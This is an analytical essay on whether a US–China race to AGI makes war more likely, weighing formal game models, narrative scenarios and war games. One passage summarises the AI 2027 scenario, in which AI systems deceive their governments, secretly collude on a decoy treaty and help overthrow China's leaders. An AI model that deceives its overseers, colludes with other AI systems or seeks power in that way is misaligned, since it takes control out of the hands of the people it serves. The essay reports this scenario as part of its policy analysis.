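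A 3 percent chance of war between the United States and China would be "low" in absolute terms but still among the gravest dangers either country faces. The working paper cites Fearon's bargaining theory and Weeks's research on autocrats, so it probably treats states as calculating actors and allows some role for domestic politics. The newsletter Import AI summarized the study's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". If that summary is right, the estimate could rise quickly as leaders' doubts about powerful AI fade.

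### Why would a monopolist be the likelier attacker?

The monopoly finding seems odd at first because a state with a monopoly has less to lose than a challenger. In the base case, a challenger that fails to stop its rival may end up subordinated, an outcome valued at −40. Suppose a monopoly is worth 20, and the rival is certain to catch up and reduce that value to 0 unless an attack stops it. If an attack has a 40 percent chance of working, the monopolist's war threshold is 0.08, compared with 0.10 for a challenger that sees an even chance of subordination.

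So among calculating states, the finding depends on the assumption that AGI makes the monopolist's attack more effective. In the table, AGI doubles that attack's chance of success from 40 to 80 percent, while the chance for a challenger's attack stays at 40 percent.

| Leader | Threshold, expected value | Threshold, prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger that sees an even chance of subordination | 0.10 | 0.04 |
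| Challenger that is certain of subordination | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Monopolist that counts the monopoly as its own | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Monopolist that still counts from its earlier position | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Prospect theory lowers the monopolist's threshold but strengthens the finding that the monopolist is the likelier attacker, provided that the monopolist counts losing the monopoly as a loss. The monopolist then accepts about three times as much risk as a challenger who is unsure of being subordinated, instead of about one and a half times. If the monopolist still sees the monopoly as a windfall, the challenger becomes the likelier attacker. Levy's view is that people adjust to gains almost immediately, which favours the first case. The finding also requires challengers to doubt that they will be subordinated, because a challenger certain of it accepts more risk than the monopolist does in either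 case.

A country with an AGI monopoly might lose it before its armed forces had learned to use it, and would then never have the 80 percent chance of success. This could happen if two views in the collection by Kreps and colleagues are right. Mueller assumes that AGI will need more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach AI milestones too close together for anyone to exploit a lead. A president might also struggle to explain to voters why their country needed to attack a rival it had already beaten to AGI.

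### Fearon on weapons, Mueller on beliefs

In his chapter in the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He describes practical obstacles to a disarming strike and limits on what any intelligence could do. For example, no intelligence could predict a choice that a general made by tossing a coin in private. Even if a country had a perfect missile shield, an enemy could still smuggle in small nuclear devices, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

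He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. A state that had lost the AGI race but was defending its independence could therefore outbid one that merely wanted to dominate it. The auction model treats each state as a single bidder with a fixed value for the prize. Under prospect theory, if the winner of the race already regarded dominance as its own, it would also be bidding to avoid a loss, and both sides might accept a dangerously high risk of war.

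Fearon takes some account of organisations. He accepts that political and organisational circumstances determine how fast a state repairs a weakened deterrent, and that some repairs would be dangerous, such as programming missiles before launch so that they need no further contact. He also thinks nuclear war is more likely to start from mutual fear in an intense crisis than from a planned first strike.

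Mueller focuses more on what leaders believe AGI can do than on what it can do. He argues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives a leader a motive to use force and deterrence then fails. A state can discourage an attack by protecting its AI industry, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive to the rival. Protection works poorly against attacks with little downside, because a rival may try them even when the odds of success are tiny. The base case gives the same result: for a leader who sees an even chance of subordination, sabotage with a 2 percent chance of success is worth trying if the risk of war is 0.1 percent.

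Two of Mueller's claims about leaders are hard to reconcile. He thinks the unpredictability of an AI race may not be a severe problem, because leaders tend not to take large risks knowingly when they go to war. But he also cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race would feel similarly desperate. Limiting the first claim to risks taken knowingly does not resolve the conflict, since Japan's leaders knew how much stronger American industry was.

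Both claims could still be true of one leader, who could look timid one year and reckless the next. As subordination goes from an even chance to a certainty, the challenger's threshold in the table rises from 0.10 to 0.27 under expected value, and from 0.04 to 0.40 under prospect theory. A forecast about Beijing therefore needs evidence of how hopeless its leaders think their position is, and Mueller offers no rule for judging that.

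The claims also point to different policies. If leaders avoid large risks, Washington can rely mainly on threats. If they act out of desperation, threats add little to a danger they already accept, and Washington has to make second place acceptable to them. Mueller's advice covers both cases. He recommends fewer vulnerabilities, better ways to identify covert attackers, and talks with China, and he warns a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival.

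Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy hedges in a similar way. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Resilience makes an attack on the United States less likely to succeed. Countermeasures make the United States less likely to be subordinated by a rival that takes the lead, which also gives it less reason to attack that rival.

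Prospect theory supports the strategy, because countermeasures keep decline from looking certain. Domestic politics makes the strategy harder to adopt, because the burdens of protection come before the benefits. Mueller notes that private AI companies can resist sacrificing efficiency for resilience. A president is also unlikely to get much credit for preventing an attack.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

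Formal models make most of their assumptions explicit, so they are easier to test against other accounts of leaders. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of getting AGI first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict.

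Let A be 100, B be 40, x be 0.2 and c be 10. If both countries keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 70. A country that accelerates alone has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − 10 = 78. Each cell below gives the American payoff first.

| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: baseline** | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
| **United States: accelerated** | 78, 42 | 60, 60 |

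Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 60 when they could have had 70. This trap exists whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, where c is the shared cost. The left side is 18 in this example, so a shared cost above 18 removes the trap. If c is 25, accelerating alone yields 63 instead of 70, so neither country wants to accelerate if the other doesn't. But a country that expects the other to accelerate will still do so, because that yields 45 instead of 27. The countries then need trust and a way to check on each other.

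Abraham and colleagues also model a game of many rounds, in which each round has a probability p of passing without AGI. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, the baseline is stable when its return per round exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than [(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]. When c is 10, this threshold is 2 if AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each round and 8 if the chance is 50 percent, so restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer.

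The model assumes that both countries assess the benefits and risks identically. Prospect theory makes restraint easier in this example because people underrate differences between middling probabilities, so raising the chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent feels less valuable than it is. The shared harm needed to remove the trap therefore falls from 18 to about 10 or 11, whether leaders measure outcomes against zero or against victory.

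Neither country can attack the other in this model. It shows how two states might race into the choice between decline and war, but not which a leader would choose. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to modeling that decision by letting the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Supporters of MAIM hope the prospect of sabotage will stop the race, whereas in Root's first game sabotage is how the two rivals compete.

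Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation may appear once the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Repeated play worsens competition in Root's model, but in the game of Abraham and colleagues it can sustain restraint if the countries are patient enough and benefit enough from restraint in the meantime.

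### Does a larger catastrophe restrain the racers?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two risk-neutral states that can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of the value. Otherwise, it causes a disaster in which each state loses D.

Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

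Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Suppose I is 10, S is 0, π is 0.8 and D is 200. A state prefers leading once V exceeds 10/0.8 = 12.5. Deployment is worth more than nothing only when V exceeds (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5. Between those values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where states rush to deploy systems that they expect to leave them worse off. If D doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays put, so a worse disaster widens the region. (Tan's proposition about the width subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but the result holds.)

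The result depends on each state assuming that, if it waits, the other will deploy. The same cancellation occurs in the RAND game once the rival accelerates, because both remaining payoffs include c. But Abraham and colleagues let the two countries avoid the shared cost together, whereas Tan starts with the race under way. Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, which conflicts with Fearon's view that a nuclear-armed loser keeps its independence. In this example, the region disappears if the follower's share reaches about 44 percent. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize, as well as making states liable for unsafe deployment.

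Prospect theory barely changes the cancellation, because Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to disregard whatever their options have in common. A leader's beliefs matter more. With D at 200, a state that thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent would deploy just to be first, even if AGI had no economic value.

In Tan's model, states also cannot attack each other. Adding that option makes the size of the disaster matter again. Suppose nuclear war is worth −100 and ruin is worth −200. Letting a rival deploy a system with a 20 percent chance of ruin then has an expected value of −40, before counting any loss from subordination to the rival. A leader would accept up to a 40 percent risk of nuclear war to stop the deployment. This assumes that the attack works unless it leads to war, and that the attacker does not then deploy an equally unsafe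 system. If ruin were worth −400, the limit would be 80 percent. A shared danger that does not slow the race could therefore still give a state a strong reason to attack.

### When would a pause serve both states?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. A frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of the superintelligence, in which case both states lose C. Each state's chance of winning depends on the frontrunner's lead and the uncertainty about the technology.

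In the model, when two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little technological uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. Between these two thresholds, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. If the winner takes less (W = 0.7), the lower threshold drops to about 0.8. When one state is far ahead, it can also pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

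Under prospect theory, a leader gives extra weight to loss of control if they see it as a loss and victory as a gain. Loss aversion alone would cut the lower limit from 1.6 to about 0.7. But if the leader already counts victory as the country's own, second place also feels like a loss, and the limit returns to 1.6. Moratoriums should therefore be easier to agree on before either side thinks it has won.

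Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and new AI safety institutes. This is fair evidence of concern, but weaker evidence that leaders would give up a lead, because a government can fund a safety institute and still race. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat nations as rational actors, although American parties compete for the presidency every four years and may favour short-term policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

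### What if a state's intentions change?

Patell and Guest include such changes in their model. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage and may be restrained or aggressive. It signals restraint, and the threatened state decides whether to attack before the advantage arrives. Spending money up front doesn't prove restraint, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would spend the money too. A promise works if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination.

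They suggest creating a penalty that large by placing American AI chips in a country outside Washington's control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. They admit that a powerful aggressor might take the chips back by force.

Even a sincere promise of restraint can fail to prevent an attack if the next government may not keep it. Let p be the chance that the restrained state turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, c the threatened state's expected loss from attacking now, and V_B its loss if the other state dominates it. The threatened state holds back only if p ≤ c/V_B. In the base case V_B is 40. If an attack carries a 10 percent risk of nuclear war and otherwise succeeds, c is 10 and the limit is 25 percent. Suppose each change of American president carries a 10 percent chance that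 the country turns aggressive and stays so. Over three changes the chance rises to about 27 percent, so the threatened state attacks even though it believes the current president is sincere.

Prospect theory raises the limit to about 38 percent, because it gives more weight to the small chance of nuclear war and less to the middling chance of betrayal. Domestic politics in the threatened state could raise or lower the limit, but the model treats that state as a single actor with fixed preferences. A ruler who would fall from power after any humiliation, for example, might attack at a much lower p.

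### Which conclusions survive the other models?

Domestic politics is the biggest problem for models that give a state fixed preferences. In the RAND game with c at 25, two countries can settle on the baseline. But a leader who expects to leave office before most of the harm arrives might count only half of it. That leader would treat c as 12.5, which is below 18, so the trap returns even though the technology has not changed. Roussel and colleagues' stable pause has the same weakness.

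Models in which players do exactly what they choose are less reliable when governments act through companies and agencies that may disobey them. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, and they show that patient countries can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate forever after a single violation. Suppose that each of two countries has an independent 5 percent chance per round that a company or agency speeds up against orders. The chance of at least one violation in ten rounds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The punishment meant to deter cheating would then probably end the agreement within ten rounds, even if neither government cheated. A more forgiving rule would make this less likely, but it would also let governments cheat more before being punished.

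Fearon's claim that no attacker could be confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power holds under all four models. It rests on engineering, and organisational failures strengthen it because the attacker's agencies also make mistakes. His guess that few leaders would try is less secure, since a desperate or badly informed leader might try anyway.

The prediction that a state will usually race if it expects its rival to race also holds up when psychology and domestic politics are considered. In the RAND game, a state that slows down alone has a smaller chance of winning and suffers the same shared harm. Prospect theory does not reverse the prediction. Voters may punish a leader who falls behind, and companies and military agencies often want to press on. The exception is a leader who thinks losing control of AGI would be many times worse than losing the race.

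Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely still holds under prospect theory as long as leaders do not see decline as certain. It is weaker for a leader who would lose office by accepting second place, and for a government whose agencies could turn a limited attack into a larger one. Their monopoly finding requires much more: the holder must already count the lead as its own, rivals must still have hope, and armed forces must be able to use AGI before the monopoly ends.

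## What do the narrative scenarios and dominance strategies assume?

A formal model needs only a state and its payoffs, but a narrative scenario has to specify which official learns that the race is lost, who else is in the room and what they do next. These details show what the scenario assumes about leaders. A reader can test those assumptions by changing the leader and keeping the other facts the same.

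### China's choices in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In one of its two endings, the United States keeps racing, and AI systems with goals their makers never intended kill humanity. In the other, the United States slows down, learns to control its AI and wins. China trails for most of the story and never attacks.

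| Point in the story | China's position | What its leaders consider | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months behind | Hawks want a national AI effort, and some Party members raise a blockade or invasion of Taiwan | The General Secretary nationalises AI research |
| August 2027 | Two months behind, with 10 percent of the world's AI computing power to America's 70 | Doves want to steal OpenBrain's model, hawks want action against Taiwan | American diplomats rebuff China's approaches |
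| November 2027, race ending | Three months behind | The General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions for a pause | The American president refuses |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Level, but OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power | Going to war if there is no mutual slowdown | Neither side acts |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Falling behind again | China makes vague threats of war | Both sides build robot armies |

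Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Washington as a group of bargaining officials and Beijing as a ruler with divided advisers. In their scenario, China's General Secretary hears from his hawks and doves, then decides alone. The American president mostly follows advice, and he turns down China's offer after OpenBrain's leaders ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?" A committee of ten officials and executives decides whether to keep using a suspect AI system. The scenario's two endings follow from this vote, which is 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so whether humanity survives depends on two members' votes.

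In the race ending, the General Secretary knows that American AI could soon bring down his government, and fears that the AI may be out of control. The president refuses a pause, and the story does not explain why the General Secretary accepts the refusal.

The General Secretary's restraint makes sense under some models. Suppose he sees an 80 percent chance of subordination and gives an attack only a 20 percent chance of success, because seizing Taiwan would cut off new chips but leave OpenBrain's existing ones running. A leader who maximizes expected value would then attack only if the risk of nuclear war was below about 9 percent, and a leader who follows prospect theory only if it was below about 4 percent. But the General Secretary could die if his government fell. If he therefore values subordination at −80 instead of −40, he would attack at any risk of nuclear war below about 36 percent,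 and his restraint is much harder to believe.

Divided leadership also makes the peace look less likely. In the slowdown ending, Chinese officials consider or threaten force at four points. If the hawks had an independent 15 percent chance of getting their way each time, their chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 percent. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, a method that can produce an improbable story even when each step is plausible.

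Kokotajlo and colleagues are open about much of this. The web version of *AI 2027* states that it aims for predictive accuracy and does not recommend either ending. In the appendices, they warn that uncertainty rises sharply after 2026, and compare forecasting the strategy of superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They also say that they wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible course, and then looked for the most likely path to a future in which humans stay in control. A nuclear war would have ruined that future, so China's restraint in the slowdown ending is weaker evidence of what they expect.

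### Obedient soldiers and disobedient machines

The plot of *AI 2027* also depends on people carrying out orders exactly. After China steals an OpenBrain model in February 2027, the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage, hit no other targets and provoke no retaliation beyond military posturing. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and no pilot or ship's captain causes an incident in the months that follow. A year later, the president chooses a strategy of outright victory. He hopes that China won't fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before the war goes nuclear. The Cuban missile crisis partly supports that hope, because leaders kept several dangerous incidents from escalating, but neither side in 1962 was trying to win outright.

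The AI systems, by contrast, behave much like the agencies in the organisational model. In the race ending, American AI persuades the generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Each system exaggerates a threat and gains more autonomy from the alarm. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's AI secretly betrays China to the American AI, and the two draft a decoy treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. China's leaders sign it without knowing they have lost. Two years later, their own AI helps overthrow them. This ending therefore does not address whether a nuclear power would knowingly accept subordination.

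In *AI 2027*, the order to shut down the suspect American system also has to work. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) differs on this point. It also gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, which would make any pause more damaging to the company that ordered it.

The decoy treaty includes a serious idea about the commitment problem. The two countries jointly design an AI whose top priority is to enforce the treaty, then gradually replace their old chips with ones that can run only that AI. A country that broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight that 30 percent of its own systems as well as all of its rival's. A rising state could therefore bind its future self, which Fearon and Powell assumed it could not do. But the method requires engineers to know how to reliably give a superintelligence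 a goal, and in the story China's engineers have failed to do so.

### Offers to a country that has lost

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a deal with China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The United States and its allies would first build a lead of perhaps two years. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepted limits on the technology. He expects China to agree because it will know that it cannot win.

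Aschenbrenner's proposal treats China as a rational unitary state choosing between the deal and defeat. China could also consider attacking, a danger Aschenbrenner recognises. He wants to make the offer partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, and he notes that everyone will have a strong incentive to disable rival computing clusters before the leader turns its AI into drone swarms or missile defences. But he would make the offer in that same period, when China would know it was losing and could still strike.

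To accept Aschenbrenner's offer, China would also have to trust the United States. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, for example with swarms of mouse-sized drones. Delaney doubts this, because such methods would probably miss some weapons and could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. If Aschenbrenner is right, nothing could force Washington to keep its word. Chinese leaders could also apply two of his own arguments to the offer. He rejects an arms control treaty between close rivals because either could secretly race ahead, and he writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition.

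Suppose China values a deal that Washington keeps at −10, since China loses rank but keeps its independence, and values a broken deal at −40. Suppose also that an attack has a 40 percent chance of success, and that the offer still stands if the attack fails without nuclear war. The table gives the resulting war thresholds.

| Chance that Washington keeps the deal, in the leader's view | Expected value | Prospect theory, counting from the present position | Prospect theory, decline already accepted |
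|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.04 | 0.03 | Below 0.01 |
| Even | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| None | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The offer works well if China fully believes it. If China has doubts, the result depends on whether its leader has accepted decline. Consider a leader who thinks the promise has an even chance of being kept, when attacking carries a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. He attacks if he still measures losses from China's present position, but holds back if he has accepted decline. Aschenbrenner's plan gives him little time to accept it, because people adjust to losses slowly and the lead may become decisive within months.

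Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* says Aschenbrenner also wants nuclear deterrence to protect American data centres. In the table, that threat would stop a leader who trusts the deal if it made nuclear war seem 4 percent likely. A leader who expects betrayal and hasn't accepted decline would have to think war at least 40 percent likely, so the threat can't replace a credible promise.

Aschenbrenner's precedent is the way the United States limited the spread of nuclear technology by offering other countries help with peaceful uses. This worked on many countries without the bomb, but not on the Soviet Union, the main rival. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused.

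Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a related proposal in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, use it to become militarily superior, and share the benefits with a growing circle of countries that supported its strategy, including the promotion of democracy. Its adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until accepting the same bargain served them better than competing. Amodei describes the optimistic outcome as an "eternal 1991", a phrase that *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes as a reason for China and Russia to worry.

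The Soviet Union accepted defeat around 1991, but it kept its nuclear deterrent, which made acceptance safe. If the coalition's superiority neutralized its rivals' deterrents, they would lose that safety. Rivals whose deterrents still worked could refuse the coalition's terms and remain secure, though poorer.

The bargain's value to a ruler also differs from its value to the country. Growth and new medicines might make it worth −10 to China as a whole, with a war threshold of 0.04. A ruler who expected the spread of democracy to lead to his own trial might value it at −80, and would then attack whatever the risk of nuclear war if the attack had a 40 percent chance of success. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference handles this problem better, provided the ruler believes it. Gradual isolation might at least give a government time to accept its decline, though hawks could also use that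 time to plan.

Some of Amodei's critics object to his assumptions about states. A writer in Current Affairs calls his view of international relations shockingly simplistic, with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the strategy harms American security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) returns to the dangers of AI. His central demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This limit might reassure a democracy's citizens more than it would reassure a foreign government that expects to be dominated.

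### Why a loser might strike

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind these strategies but draw the opposite conclusion. They openly assume that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed, rational actors that put survival first. If such a state were losing the race, it might try a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, because American retaliation would not be certain. They write that full nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker about as much as an American superintelligence would. In the base case, this means valuing subordination at −100, which raises the war threshold at middling odds from 10 to 40 percent. Their warning depends heavily on that comparison and on the attacker's forces keeping the attack limited.

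In their view, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand superintelligence, if it could hide its progress, or if its rivals thought they might win. They expect rivals to think this only if the race is so close that nobody has time for safety. Prospect theory suggests that a smaller chance of winning would be enough. If an attack has a 40 percent chance of success, the threshold is 0.40 for a leader who is certain of subordination, but about 0.17 for one who sees a 10 percent chance of escaping it.

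In their analysis, better security gives a rival more reason to attack, because the rival can no longer keep up by stealing American research. The same thing happens in *AI 2027*, where American investigators catch the last Chinese spy in August 2027, as China's leaders are debating harsher options.

Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable because they model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read the usual way, their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, but their text makes the ranking clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

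That low bar comes from the payoffs. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, racing alone −5, racing together −20 and falling behind −40. This is still a trust dilemma, but a state now needs to be more than 80 percent confident that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. Domestic politics could remove the dilemma. If winning the race alone would bring a president political rewards worth 10, racing alone is worth 5, and the president races even against a rival who is sure to hold back. Katzke and Futerman discuss domestic politics mainly when they warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could overthrow American democracy, a prospect that might also tempt those people to race.

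A gloomier article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in the "suicide region" that Tan also describes. It argues that deterrence cannot stop the race because states view certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a high chance of catastrophe. The article treats leaders as rational states with extreme values, whose only choice is whether to deploy.

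Like Tan's result, this holds only if each state expects the other to deploy, and the result changes if a state can also attack. Suppose ruin is worth −100 and either side's AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing it, so racing is worth −50. A state with a 40 percent chance of ending the race by force would then attack if the risk of nuclear war were below 40 percent. The article's premises support a prediction of war at least as well as one of a reckless race.

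Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war, and would then either give in to intimidation or be defeated with acceptable losses. They call this a tall order. Yet they doubt that a preventive war is likely at present, partly because policymakers without concrete evidence will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Leaders who are calm because they underestimate the danger could quickly become alarmed. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an explosive rate.

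*AI 2027* puts China in that position by August 2027, and China only talks. The two works therefore disagree about how a well-informed, frightened government behaves. No past case settles the matter. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, but if Robert Kennedy was right about the president's advisers, the outcome of that crisis depended on who was president.

### A deal before anyone has lost

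*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a later work by the team behind *AI 2027*, sets out a plan that the team does recommend. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement by AI, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly, sharing everything except the models themselves. A Lawfare podcast calls the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work.

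The timing avoids the weakness in Aschenbrenner's offer, because China gets a deal while it still has something to bargain with and doesn't have to accept defeat first. Its leaders should therefore be much less willing to attack than leaders who expect to lose everything.

Plan A depends more on Washington. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a personal account by one of the people involved, attributes the proposal to a "hypothetical wise statesman president" whose government has become convinced it cannot control events while the race continues. In *AI 2027*, a different president turns down a similar offer from China because he is winning. US Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

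## What do war games and simulated crises show?

Vance was answering a journalist's hypothetical question. In a war game, players have to act on such questions, and other players respond to their choices. The game can show which options a group thinks of, what information it asks for, and how one side's precautions look to the other. Formal models leave most of this out, and scenario writers have to imagine it.

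Games are much worse at measuring how much risk a leader would accept. Players who order a strike don't risk losing their office, their country or their lives, and the designers decide what players know, what they can do and what the consequences are. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games give players a strong, unrealistic bias towards action. People who have set aside time to play out a crisis have little reason to wait. League and Dawson also say that most of the supposedly scientific war games they reviewed had too few control runs and did not properly test their findings for statistical significance.

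The players are seldom the people who would decide in a real crisis, though there are exceptions. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on members of Congress who weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Choosing how to respond to an attack is a different decision from starting one.

### Do players attack rival AI programmes?

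In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies racing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. That is the motive in the base case, in which a state attacks before its rival gains an advantage. Earlier in the games, players used force mostly over Taiwan, and stealing a rival's models or algorithms was one of their most common moves.

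After running these games, the facilitators were much more worried about direct military conflict over AI. They also came to believe that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good outcome. With such an agreement, they could more easily accept China winning the race. This supports the part of Aschenbrenner's offer that promises not to interfere in China's affairs, although players in a game risk nothing if the other side breaks such a promise.

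These lessons come from a structured interview with the three lead facilitators, so "often" reflects their judgement rather than a measured rate. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. It can show where racing might lead, but because it starts from conditions that resemble a race, it can't show that governments will race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore goes too far in reporting that the project "validates" alarm about runaway competition.

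The designers' judgement also affects what an aggressive move leads to. In a session described in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The people running the game, not the players, decided that the embargo would have this effect.

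Intelligence Rising provides less evidence about individual leaders. The facilitators found that American elections disrupted long-term strategy and that China was generally more consistent. But they also found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. A Western player's portrayal of Xi Jinping is therefore probably a poor guide to how Xi would act.

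Players in the RAND exercises act as advisers. RAND researchers have run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Predd and colleagues report on six runs of one scenario, called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government support. The players discussed options their staffs presented, in a meeting chaired by a simulated national security adviser, and recommended a course to the president.

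The published summary describes no attack on the Chinese programme. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players spent much of the debate on whether the technical claims were true, and they often called for investment and looser energy rules.

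The two sets of games may have turned out differently because of how certain the loss looked. An Intelligence Rising team that attacks at the end of a race knows that its rival is about to deploy. The RAND players had an intelligence report about a plan and a company's claim about itself. Expected value and prospect theory both predict that players will be more willing to attack in the first situation, so the difference doesn't favour either theory. It suggests that a government might debate calmly for months and still attack at the end of the race.

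The RAND games also fit the organisational model in one respect, since players worked from options that someone else had prepared. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that players in another of the exercises prioritised having a detailed response plan before the crisis began.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

War games with human players are slow and expensive, so some researchers have used language models instead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions,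 ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

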